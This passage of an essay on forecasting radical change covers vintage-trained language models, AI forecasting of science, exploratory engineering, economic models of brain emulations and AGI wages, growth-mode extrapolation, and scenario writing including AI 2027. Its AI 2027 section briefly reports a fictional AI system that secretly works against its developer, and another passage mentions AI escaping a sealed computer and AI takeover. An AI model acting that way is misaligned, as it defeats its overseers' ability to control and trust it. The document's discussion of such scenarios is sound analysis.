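Asked about 2026, talkie described iron railways across Europe and steamships that connect London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in less than a week. Talkie was presumably trained on a lot of nineteenth-century writing, and its answer resembles a blend of old books more than the opinion of a well-informed person in 1930, who would have known about aeroplanes. Talkie's failure to predict something therefore doesn't show that the information was missing in 1930.

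Chronologic gives another reason for caution. The conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on questions of historical knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Excluding later text leaves much less to train a model on, and a weak model will miss things a strong one could have worked out from the same text.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports how a model from April 2026, trained on Classical Chinese, responded to new terms supplied without the concepts behind them. It explained the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty, artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its explanations were grammatically perfect but completely wrong. This resembles the case of MacIntyre's cave-dwellers, but lack of a concept isn't the only possible cause, because GPT-2 XL, an older English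 model tested in the same paper, invented facts about fictional technology just as fluently.

### Can a vintage model reach a later discovery?

The experiment most relevant to Popper's argument would test whether a vintage model can make a discovery that people made after its cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets for talkie, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no attempts.

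Researchers tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program. They showed the models a few Python programs and asked for new ones. The models improved slowly with size but did far worse than models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, one of the models, talkie, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

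That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, even though talkie's training text contained nothing about digital computers. But talkie depended heavily on the examples it was given, and a forecaster gets no examples from the future.

Testing whether a model could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 would raise a similar problem. The experimenter knows the answer, and the wording of the question can give away part of it. If the model succeeded, it would show that a path existed from the physics of 1911 to Einstein's theory, but not that a physicist at the time could have picked that path from the many that led nowhere.

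### Forecasting recent science

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested modern models on discoveries made after their training cutoffs. They turned 4,760 scientific advances in eight fields, from January 2024 to March 2026, into questions for six models. Unlike Albright, they started from what had happened, so their study comes closer to measuring coverage.

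The models did well when choosing from a list of answers. Asked which of four approaches would lead to an advance, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing. When it had to propose its own approach, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what scientists actually did, the highest score of the six models.

People have much the same difficulty with the catch-all. Choosing between stated possibilities is a different task from thinking of the right one. From GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.4, the score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for matching the approach that succeeded rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. An idea that matches poorly may still be good, since a problem can have several solutions and scientists may have tried another one first.

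The models also had to say whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, with some descriptions altered to make them false. None scored above 53 percent, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. But GPT-5.4 scored only about 50 percent even on advances from before its cutoff, so its low score on later ones may be due more to how narrow and detailed the claims were than to the difficulty of forecasting.

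The models also tended to predict dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 expected one finding about opioid drugs in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Wu and colleagues describe this as a systematic bias, but their choice of events could produce the same pattern, because every advance in the study had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that half of a group of advances will come within a year and the rest in about ten years. A study that ends after one year will include only the early half, and the forecaster's average date will look far too late.

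People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison. Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions and 67 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5 and 40 percent correctly. But the advances had already happened, and the participants may have known something about them, even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o also did much worse than GPT-5.4 on the multiple-choice questions.

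*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks taken from 30 scientific papers and found that they faltered on papers from after their cutoffs. Together, the two studies give good reason to doubt that a model's grasp of existing science will extend to new science. They are weaker evidence about a transition, because almost all the advances were ordinary progress in established fields. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the same limits apply to whole fields or to new scientific paradigms.

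Even their open-ended questions gave the model the problem to solve, whereas a forecaster in 1890 didn't know that parking would be a problem.

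## Forecasts built on what is expected to stay the same

Some forecasters try to allow for undiscovered knowledge by starting from invariants, which are laws, limits or regularities that they expect to hold both before and after a transition. Someone in 1890 could have been sure that vehicles in 1920 would still need energy and that days would still last 24 hours, but nobody could have predicted the car suburb from those two facts. Forecasters have therefore looked for more informative invariants in physics, economic theory and the long record of economic growth.

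### What physics permits

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building objects atom by atom, designs machines that nobody can make yet, using only well-understood physics. He calls this method exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* contrasts it with ordinary engineering because its designs lead only to knowledge of what a future factory could produce, not to a product. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler worked through designs for gears, bearings, computers and whole factories with molecular-scale parts.

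Rockets are the standard example of a successful forecast. Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques to build a large one, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). But engineers understood how rockets work and could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

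The calculation is short. If a rocket throws out exhaust at speed $v_e$, and burning its fuel reduces its mass from $m_0$ to $m_1$, it gains a speed of

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance, and the exhaust from a chemical fuel leaves the rocket at about 3 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket would therefore have to be more than 95 percent fuel by weight at launch. If tanks and engines make up 10 percent of that weight, it can't reach orbit even without cargo.

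Suppose a rocket has two stages that each supply half the speed needed to reach orbit, and it drops the first when that stage is empty. Each stage needs 79 percent of its starting weight as fuel and 10 percent as tanks and engines, which leaves 11 percent for whatever it carries. The first stage carries the second, so the cargo is 11 percent of 11 percent, or about 1.2 percent of the launch weight. If the tanks and engines turn out to need 15 percent, three stages can still put 0.8 percent into orbit. Because nobody can test the rocket, the designer makes pessimistic assumptions like this one and checks that the design still works.

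The method gives a lower bound on what is possible. Let $P(d)$ be the performance of a design $d$ that would work, and $P^*$ the best performance that physical law allows. Then

$$P^* \ge P(d).$$

The first rocket design will still work even if inventors later find much better ones. Popper's argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to exploratory engineering, because the forecaster needs to know only that today's physics will still be roughly right, not what people will discover. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because the forecaster would have to show that no design could do better, including designs nobody has thought of.

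Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, insists that designs rely on mature physics and include generous safety margins. Wormholes fail this test because the theory behind them is too new. A forecast that meteorologists will learn to predict the weather far ahead also fails, because that would take new science, not just new engineering. Szabo argues that designs within these limits establish what *can* happen, not what will.

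Nature sometimes provides a lower bound on what is physically possible. *The industrial explosion* uses bacteria to help judge how fast robots could build more robots, since small organisms copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in about twenty minutes, so physical law must allow self-copying machinery at that speed, though it may not allow a car factory to copy itself that fast.

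A lower bound is only as reliable as the claim that the design would work. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, by a critic of Drexler's programme, finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law, but still describes difficulties. According to Drexler's own summary, quoted in The New Atlantis, a US National Research Council committee similarly found in 2006 that the analysis used accepted science and addressed the main technical questions, but that theoretical calculations were not enough. The early rocket engineers had more evidence that their designs would work, because people had been firing small rockets for centuries.

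A forecaster can know that a design is sound without knowing when it will be built. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson accepted that physical law allows factories like Drexler's, and that they would eventually waste less material and need shorter supply chains. But he pointed out that this is consistent with technology improving at today's rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia while incomes fall to subsistence. He guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to such factories in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. A reader replied that this might be right if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could speed it up.

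Hanson is more critical of Drexler's forecasts about society. Drexler expects cheap manufacturing to give most people enough, leaving nations with less to fight over. Hanson calls this wishful thinking, because people with less energy and worse designs than their neighbours would still feel poor and would still compete. Similarly, someone in 1903 could have worked out that rockets could reach orbit, but not that governments racing to build nuclear missiles would pay for the first ones to get there.

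Szabo proposed narrowing this gap with "exploratory business plans", spreadsheets of costs and cash flows for ventures such as mining gold on Mars. But these plans need prices, which can't be derived from physics.

### Economic theory and copied brains

Hanson's method is to assume one new technology and apply existing theory, mostly textbook economics with some physics and psychology, to nearly everything else. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the technology is brain emulation. Engineers scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model that responds to inputs as the original would. They can do this without understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson calls such a mind an em, and assumes that cheap ems arrive before any other kind of AI that can match people at most jobs.

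The book's result about wages follows from supply and demand alone. Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour, and the hardware, energy and cooling for an em cost $1 an hour. A firm can then make up to $49 an hour by running another copy of an em who is already a good programmer. As firms add copies, programmers become more plentiful and their wage falls until it is close to $1 and copying is no longer profitable. High wages don't have this effect today because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another programmer. Em wages therefore settle near the cost of running an em, which Hanson expects to be far below what it costs to sustain a human body. People with biological bodies would have to live on property, savings or charity.

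Hanson also concludes that ems who work together would crowd into a few very dense cities. An em's speed depends on its hardware, and over a wide range of speeds, an em that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much per hour by the clock. The same amount of work therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, and Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical. If people in conversation can tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second, ems at that speed can tolerate a ten-thousandth of a second by the clock, in which light travels 30 kilometres. A question and its answer have to make a round trip, so two ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a longer delay.

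This derivation combines a physical constant, the speed of light, with a fact about human brains, the delay they can tolerate. The fact about brains applies to ems only because an em is a copy of a human brain, and this is a large part of why ems are attractive to a forecaster.

Even so, economists and psychologists based their theories on people who have one body, one childhood and no copies. Nobody has observed how people bargain with copies of themselves, or how they feel about starting a copy for an afternoon's work and then ending it, which Hanson expects to be routine. He also expects employers to copy the best workers so often that most ems descend from a few hundred people, so averages across humanity may not describe them. As in the Lucas critique, the old measurements may fail because the circumstances behind them have changed.

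The wage result is more robust, because it requires only that someone wants a profit and is free to make copies. But that freedom depends on institutions, and the wage could stay well above $1 if the law let each em veto further copies or if the best programmers formed a cartel.

Hanson defended this kind of reasoning long before the book. In July 1998, Clemmensen claimed on a mailing list that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence that physics doesn't rule out. Hanson replied that people know a great deal that they can't derive from first principles, and that this knowledge isn't tied to particular years. The best banking experts, for instance, already know things relevant to banking after a singularity. Hanson also saw no horizon beyond which knowledge suddenly runs out. People in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and would probably know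 even more about it in another ten years.

Clemmensen answered that banking would be irrelevant if there were only one superintelligence, and that its art might be as foreign to us as ours is to chimpanzees. He added that humanity's vast knowledge had also produced communism and Freudian psychology. He thought the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was likely.

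Clemmensen's remark about banking is the most serious objection, because prices, wages and loans all need at least two parties, and that condition could fail. *The Age of Em* meets this objection by assuming many human minds, so its conclusions depend on brain emulation coming first. AI developers have since made far more progress by training language models than anyone has by scanning brains. The book's argument about wages still applies to such models, since firms can copy software cheaply, but the parts that rely on human psychology are much less likely to hold.

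### An economy in which computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about wages from a formal model with no psychology in it. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for putting the definition in economic terms, which lets economists analyse the consequences rigorously. For each kind of work $\omega$, the amount done is

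$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is the human labour that goes into it, $Q$ the computing power, or compute, and $\alpha$ the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

He also separates bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work. Hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

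A small example of the model has 100 workers and two kinds of work, calculating and designing. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each, so both are bottlenecks. One unit of compute does one unit of calculating, but replacing a designer takes four units.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
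| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

At first compute is scarce, so firms use it only for calculating. All the workers design, and their wage rises because each has more calculations to work with. Above 400 units, it becomes profitable to use some compute for designing too. A worker is then worth four units of compute, each of which adds a quarter of a unit to output, so the wage stays at 1 however much the economy grows.

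Restrepo proves this in general. In the long run, the wage for any skill is at most the value of the compute needed to replace it. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate them. If $H$ is the compute needed to replace all human workers and $Q$ the total supply, then

$$\text{labour's share} \le \frac{H}{Q+H}$$

which tends to zero as $Q$ grows. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{21}$ operations per second for all the world's computers, and $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for one brain. Eight billion brains would come to between $8 \times 10^{25}$ and $8 \times 10^{27}$, so compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the limit on labour's share fell to half.

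How the wage and output reach their final levels also matters. The table assumes that programmers knew how to automate design all along. If they had learned how only when compute reached 10,000 units, the wage would have climbed to 5 and then dropped immediately to 1, as output jumped from 1,000 to 2,600.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it, where "before" means an economy with no compute at all. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce as they used to. In the example, workers who can do both jobs would earn 0.5 in an economy without compute, so a wage of 1 is an improvement, though not for designers who had been earning 5. The proof also assumes that only compute and skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, but he expects AI to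 help expand the supply of both.

In Hanson's em economy, competing firms keep making ems until each earns about what it costs to run. Restrepo's workers earn what the equivalent compute is worth to its users, which can differ greatly from what the compute costs. Restrepo takes the supply of compute at each date as given, so its owners may receive far more than it cost to build.

Restrepo's results hold only if much of the present stays the same. They assume that markets stay competitive, workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output, people move freely between jobs, and, presumably, courts still enforce property rights in data centres. If one company owned all the compute, or a government seized it, the model might still show the value of a worker's output but not the worker's pay. Restrepo considers sharing the income from compute through a universal income or public ownership.

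The model also starts from a complete list of the kinds of valuable work. If computers can do new kinds of work too, those kinds needn't change the result about wages, so the forecaster doesn't have to name them. But Restrepo says that future people's preferences and problems will help decide which work is a bottleneck, and this determines which jobs people keep.

### Trends in computing after AGI

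*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), relies less on economic theory. Its subject is how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. They treat three trends as invariants. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

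Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, so "effective compute" would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years. Each AI system that can run today could then run in more copies than there are people. If investment did not grow, they estimate that the cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 after a decade.

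These totals depend heavily on the yearly rates. If effective compute grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the ten-year total would be about a thousandth as large. The investment trend is the least likely to last, since ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by about 9,500. Spending that started at 0.1% of world output would end at more than nine times today's world output. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by giving the lower figure, and warn that more advanced systems may need much more compute per task.

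They claim more than Restrepo about machines and less about society. They expect the intellectual work that AI can do today to become a cheap commodity, which they say would affect jobs, education and politics, among other things. But they say the exact effect on the economy and jobs depends on further assumptions, and they leave robotics and legal constraints out of their forecasts. They doubt that AGI would bring a single step change and think a series of transformations may be more likely.

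Their report and Restrepo's model can be combined. If the whole stock of compute grew at the combined rate of their two hardware trends, 3.75 times a year, it would match eight billion brains in about nine to twelve years. If computers could also do every job by then, Restrepo's limit on labour's share would be one half. The growth assumption extends a decade's trend by another decade, and nobody knows when computers will be able to do every job.

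### The pattern of past transitions

Earlier transitions might show what to expect from the next one, even without a theory of how it will work. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's work on growth modes as the main attempt its author knows of to ask whether an even faster mode might come. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. His preferred fit in the May 2000 revision has three economic modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

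| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next speed-up matches one of the three earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next speed-up will come in about 2067 or 2075. Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but says that similar forecasts would have sounded just as fantastic before earlier transitions.

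This yields only a growth rate and a rough date, with almost nothing about how people would live. But Hanson suggests looking for a new growth mode inside the old economy, in something already growing at the future rate. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double. His modern candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. But he acknowledges that most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so this test would give many false alarms.

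The industrial figure needs explaining, because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. Hanson combined an older mode $x$ and a newer one $y$ as

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

where a small $a$ makes the change from one to the other gradual. His fit put the industrial transition only halfway through in 2020, with the full speed still to come. At the halfway point, the formula makes growth the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. In the decade before 2020, official figures put world growth at between 3 and 4 percent. Official figures may understate growth, as they did for lighting, but they give no sign of the acceleration in the model.

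Adding the modes together fits the past almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. The simple sum needs four economic modes and puts the next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. When Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth in world product over the twentieth century, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. His published forecast has changed accordingly, from a doubling time between one month and four years in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* to one measured in days in the December 2000 version (Hanson 2000).

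Three speed-ups are a very small sample to generalise from. If they and the next one are independent draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from three and a half days to seven weeks. But the first speed-up compares economic growth with growth in the size of animals' brains, which Hanson concedes aren't directly comparable. Without it, the interval runs from an hour and a half to seven years, which allows for the possibility of no speed-up at all.

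The ancient data are also weak. Hanson's series has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, which he took from genetic research. For most of the record, world product is inferred from population by assuming that consumption per person hardly changed. The population figures are also rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the source for much of the series, put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By those figures, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, the doubling time instead rose from about 1,670 years to about 2,040.

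### A single accelerating curve

That sensitivity matters even more for models in which growth speeds up continuously. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy replaced the separate modes with one rule, under which a larger economy grows faster. One explanation, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, is that more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. Without the random part, the core of such a model is

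$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $y$ is world product and $s$ and $B$ are positive constants. With $B = 0$ this is ordinary exponential growth. With $B = 0.5$, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 41 percent. Successive doublings then take less and less time, and output reaches infinity after $1/(Bg)$ years, where $g$ is today's growth rate. At 3 percent, that is 67 years.

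Roodman's fit to about 12,000 years of data gave 2047 as the median date for output to become infinite. He didn't expect that to happen, and read the result as a sign that human history has been less stable than a steady growth rate suggests.

His model also includes random shocks whose effects carry forward in time. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman, explains why a model needs something like this. If a model is just a curve plus an error, and nobody specifies how the errors behave, any curve fits the data, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Specifying the shocks lets a statistician judge how surprising each observation is, given the earlier ones. But the commenter concedes that the data are too poor to be sure that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than verbal argument.

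Recent data are better, and they don't favour a continuous speed-up. World economic growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century, as population growth slowed. Defenders of the model can reply that more output stopped leading to more people, and that AI could restore the feedback by supplying researchers who aren't people. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on a view about what AI will do as well as on the historical curve.

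Restrepo extends his own model to an economy where computers also do the research. If $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute, output grows at

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. This is faster growth but not an explosion, because the growth of compute comes from outside the model. If a fixed share of output paid for new computers instead, more output would bring more compute, which would bring more output and better technology. The equations would then reach infinity in a finite time, like Roodman's.

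### Choosing what to hold fixed

Hanson made two different forecasts in one week by holding different things fixed. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated 1 June 1998, he held human patience fixed. People's reluctance to wait for a return normally limits how much they invest, but when a technology pays well enough, only the world's wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to this faster kind of growth in about a century and a half. Four days later, his message on growth modes suggested that the next mode might arrive within about fifty years. Both forecasts started from regularities in past growth, and the past record doesn't show which regularity will last.

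AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* has the same difficulty choosing a period. It says it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long trend of accelerating growth or the recent trend of stagnation.

How long a regularity has lasted is an unreliable guide to whether it will continue. In 1800, one of the best-established regularities in economics was that population grows to absorb any gain in output, which keeps most people near subsistence. This had held, at least roughly, for thousands of years, and Hanson's data series depends on it. Over the next two centuries, output grew much faster than population, and the regularity failed in one country after another.

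Popper's distinction between laws and trends helps somewhat here, and AI Impacts in effect applies it to population. Populations can't double much faster than every ten or twenty years without radical changes in fertility. This should limit economic growth, but the limit may not matter if machines can replace human labour. The distinction is harder to apply when a trend depends on what people choose to do. Someone who applied it to subsistence incomes in 1800 could have seen that machines might raise output faster than families grew. To conclude that incomes would stay high, they would also have had to foresee that people would choose to have fewer children as they got richer, when most of what they knew suggested that prosperity led to larger families.

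## Scenarios, revised forecasts and plans for several futures

A forecaster who can't tell which regularity will last can describe the future each one would lead to, instead of predicting a single future. A decision-maker can then look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of these futures.

### Writing a future step by step

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one possible future, which need not be the most probable. Herman Kahn borrowed the word from the film business in the 1950s, when he was studying nuclear war at RAND, an American research organisation. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate. He wrote out sequences of events that began with a crisis, and asked at each step what the people in charge would know and what choices they would still have. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener extended long-running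 trends into a "surprise-free" world and then described variations on it.

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planners at the oil company Shell began by separating what was bound to happen from what was still open. In Wack's example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be sure a flood will arrive within days. The planners thought a steep rise in the oil price was similarly bound to happen, because demand was growing faster than the exporting countries would want to increase production. Shell's managers had therefore already considered a price shock when one came in 1973.

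Planners can also generate futures mechanically, using a technique called morphological analysis. They list the factors that matter and the possible values of each, combine them in every way, and delete the combinations that can't occur. CFG, a European think tank, used elements of this technique in its work on advanced AI, along with structured discussions among experts. Our forecaster of 1890 might have chosen the speed of ordinary transport (slow or fast), its source of power (animals, steam or electricity) and the direction of the city's growth (outwards or upwards). That gives twelve combinations, or ten after deleting the two that combine fast transport with animal power. One of the ten is a city that spreads outwards and has fast electric transport, which is closer to the car suburb than anything on the forecaster's original list.

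This partly makes up for a short list, but it can't supply a factor that nobody has thought of, so petrol and parking would still be missing. CFG also warns that the rapid feedback loops in AI development make long-range scenario planning harder, and it doesn't claim that everybody can reuse its approach.

### The scenario that stopped at 2026

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. Authors usually choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo objected that real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point.

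The probability of such a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_5 \mid x_1, \dots, x_4)$$

If each year's events had a 50 percent chance given the years before, which is generous for anything so detailed, the whole path would have about a 3 percent chance. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and said only that he knew of no equally detailed path that was clearly more plausible. In *What 2026 looks like* he challenged anyone who later held the divergence against him to produce a better story they had written in 2021.

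In *What 2026 looks like* he said he would keep writing until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", and that he was posting the first five years to get feedback that would help with the rest. He never finished the next part. He found it difficult and confusing to write about AI taking over, and in 2025 he said he had "chickened out". Vinge got stuck at the same point in the 1960s. An author who writes year by year has to work out the decisions that lead to the next year, and by 2027 in his story AI systems would have been making many of them.

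Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that someone who hadn't checked the date of the 2021 story might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo has evaluated it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. An independent assessment would be stronger evidence than either, but even a garbled forecast of those years was impressive, because few people outside the field had used a language model when Kokotajlo wrote it.

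### Past the point where AI exceeds people

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues continued the story in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems overtake people at every task by the end of 2027. The scenario draws on trends, comments from experts, Kokotajlo's experience of working at OpenAI, and more than a dozen tabletop exercises, or war games, involving hundreds of people. In these games, players act as governments or companies and respond to each other's moves, which can reveal reactions that extrapolating trends would miss.

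The team intended *AI 2027* as a middle-of-the-range forecast. A reviewer who had played the war game says the scenario deliberately assumes that nothing especially strange happens and that trends continue. In it, for instance, OpenBrain's next data centres can train a model with $10^{28}$ operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 required. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The authors call this part "substantially more grounded than what follows".

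From 2027, *AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier instead of the old trends, because AI now does much of the research and those trends no longer determine how fast it improves. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, makes as much progress in one week with its AI systems as it would have made in a week and a half without them. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 when OpenBrain is training its next model, and about 10 by mid-2027.

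A multiplier measures the speed of progress but not how far it can go. Suppose the cost of training a given model has been halving every year, and the multiplier suddenly rises to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. But Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that researchers would soon reach limits, perhaps after the same five to ten halvings that would have taken people five to ten years. Five halvings would cut the cost to about 3% of its original level, and ten would cut it to about 0.1%. Researchers would reach the limit sooner with a larger multiplier, but forecasters couldn't use the multiplier to work out where in that range the limit lies.

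The kind of detail also changes as the scenario goes on. For 2025 it makes checkable predictions, such as that the best AI agents will cost hundreds of dollars a month. By late 2027 it describes an AI system that secretly works against the company that built it. The authors couldn't infer what such a system would want by extending a trend, so they wrote a separate forecast of AI goals, and the story has more than one ending. They regard their 2027 as roughly a median guess but think events could plausibly go five times faster or slower, so that year's changes could take ten weeks or five years.

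### The grade for 2025

The team compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an "automated coder" would arrive in 2028, according to Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

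If the pace stays constant at 65 percent of the scenario's, an event that the scenario puts 24 months after publication would take $24/0.65$, or about 37 months, and happen in May 2028. If the pace rose to 75 percent, it would take 32 months and happen in December 2027.

This is a good result for such a specific forecast, even though the authors graded it themselves. But they graded only years in which people still did most of the research. AI research might run into diminishing returns as soon as machines take it over, or it might speed up tenfold. Events in 2025 could have been identical in either case, and the scenario would have received the same grade. A constant 65 percent is also hard to reconcile with a scenario of accelerating progress, because any delay to the first AI researchers would also delay the progress they were supposed to make.

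### What will look obvious afterwards

The team might also have left something out. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post, warns that forecasters may be overlooking an important feature of how advanced AI will arrive, one that will probably look foreseeable afterwards. The post's author had overestimated how much lockdowns would change the course of the Covid pandemic, by assuming that people in places without lockdowns would carry on as normal. Many of them stayed at home without being told to when hospitals filled up and acquaintances fell ill.

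Forecasts of AI had similar gaps. Many people who worried about AI didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm the public and make it easier to ask for new policies. They had also spent years considering whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, but by one account hardly anyone pointed out that companies might connect increasingly capable systems to the internet because it was profitable.

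On this account, the forecasters predicted some narrow quantity well but neglected the changes it would cause. The post calls such forecasts "incongruent" and suggests checking for them, perhaps by writing scenarios. For example, an 1890 forecast that cheap cars would fill the city of 1920, but that everybody would still live within five miles of work, would have been incongruent. A forecaster who checked it and asked why nobody had moved might have predicted the suburb.

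The post acknowledges that all this may be hindsight bias. We now see only the reaction that occurred, but a forecaster in 1890 could have imagined many reactions to fast vehicles that seemed just as natural. Cities might have banned them from crowded streets, or people might have kept their old homes and enjoyed shorter journeys. Each missed feature may have been foreseeable on its own, but that hardly helps a forecaster who has fifty candidates and no way to rank them. In a fair test, forecasters would write down the reactions they expected and later count how many never happened.

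### Revised and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also make short-range forecasts and revise them as evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's team plans to do this every quarter. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of human work to one.

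Suppose the AI of the day needed ten more doublings to reach a three-year horizon. They would take 55 months at 5.5 months each, or 40 months at 4 months each. Lowering the required horizon to one year removes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, of the doublings and leaves 34 months at the faster rate. The team's forecast dates moved by less than this because its full model has other parts. METR's measurements prompted most of the change in doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon as a judgement call, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Neither change concerns what the world would be like once the automated coder existed.

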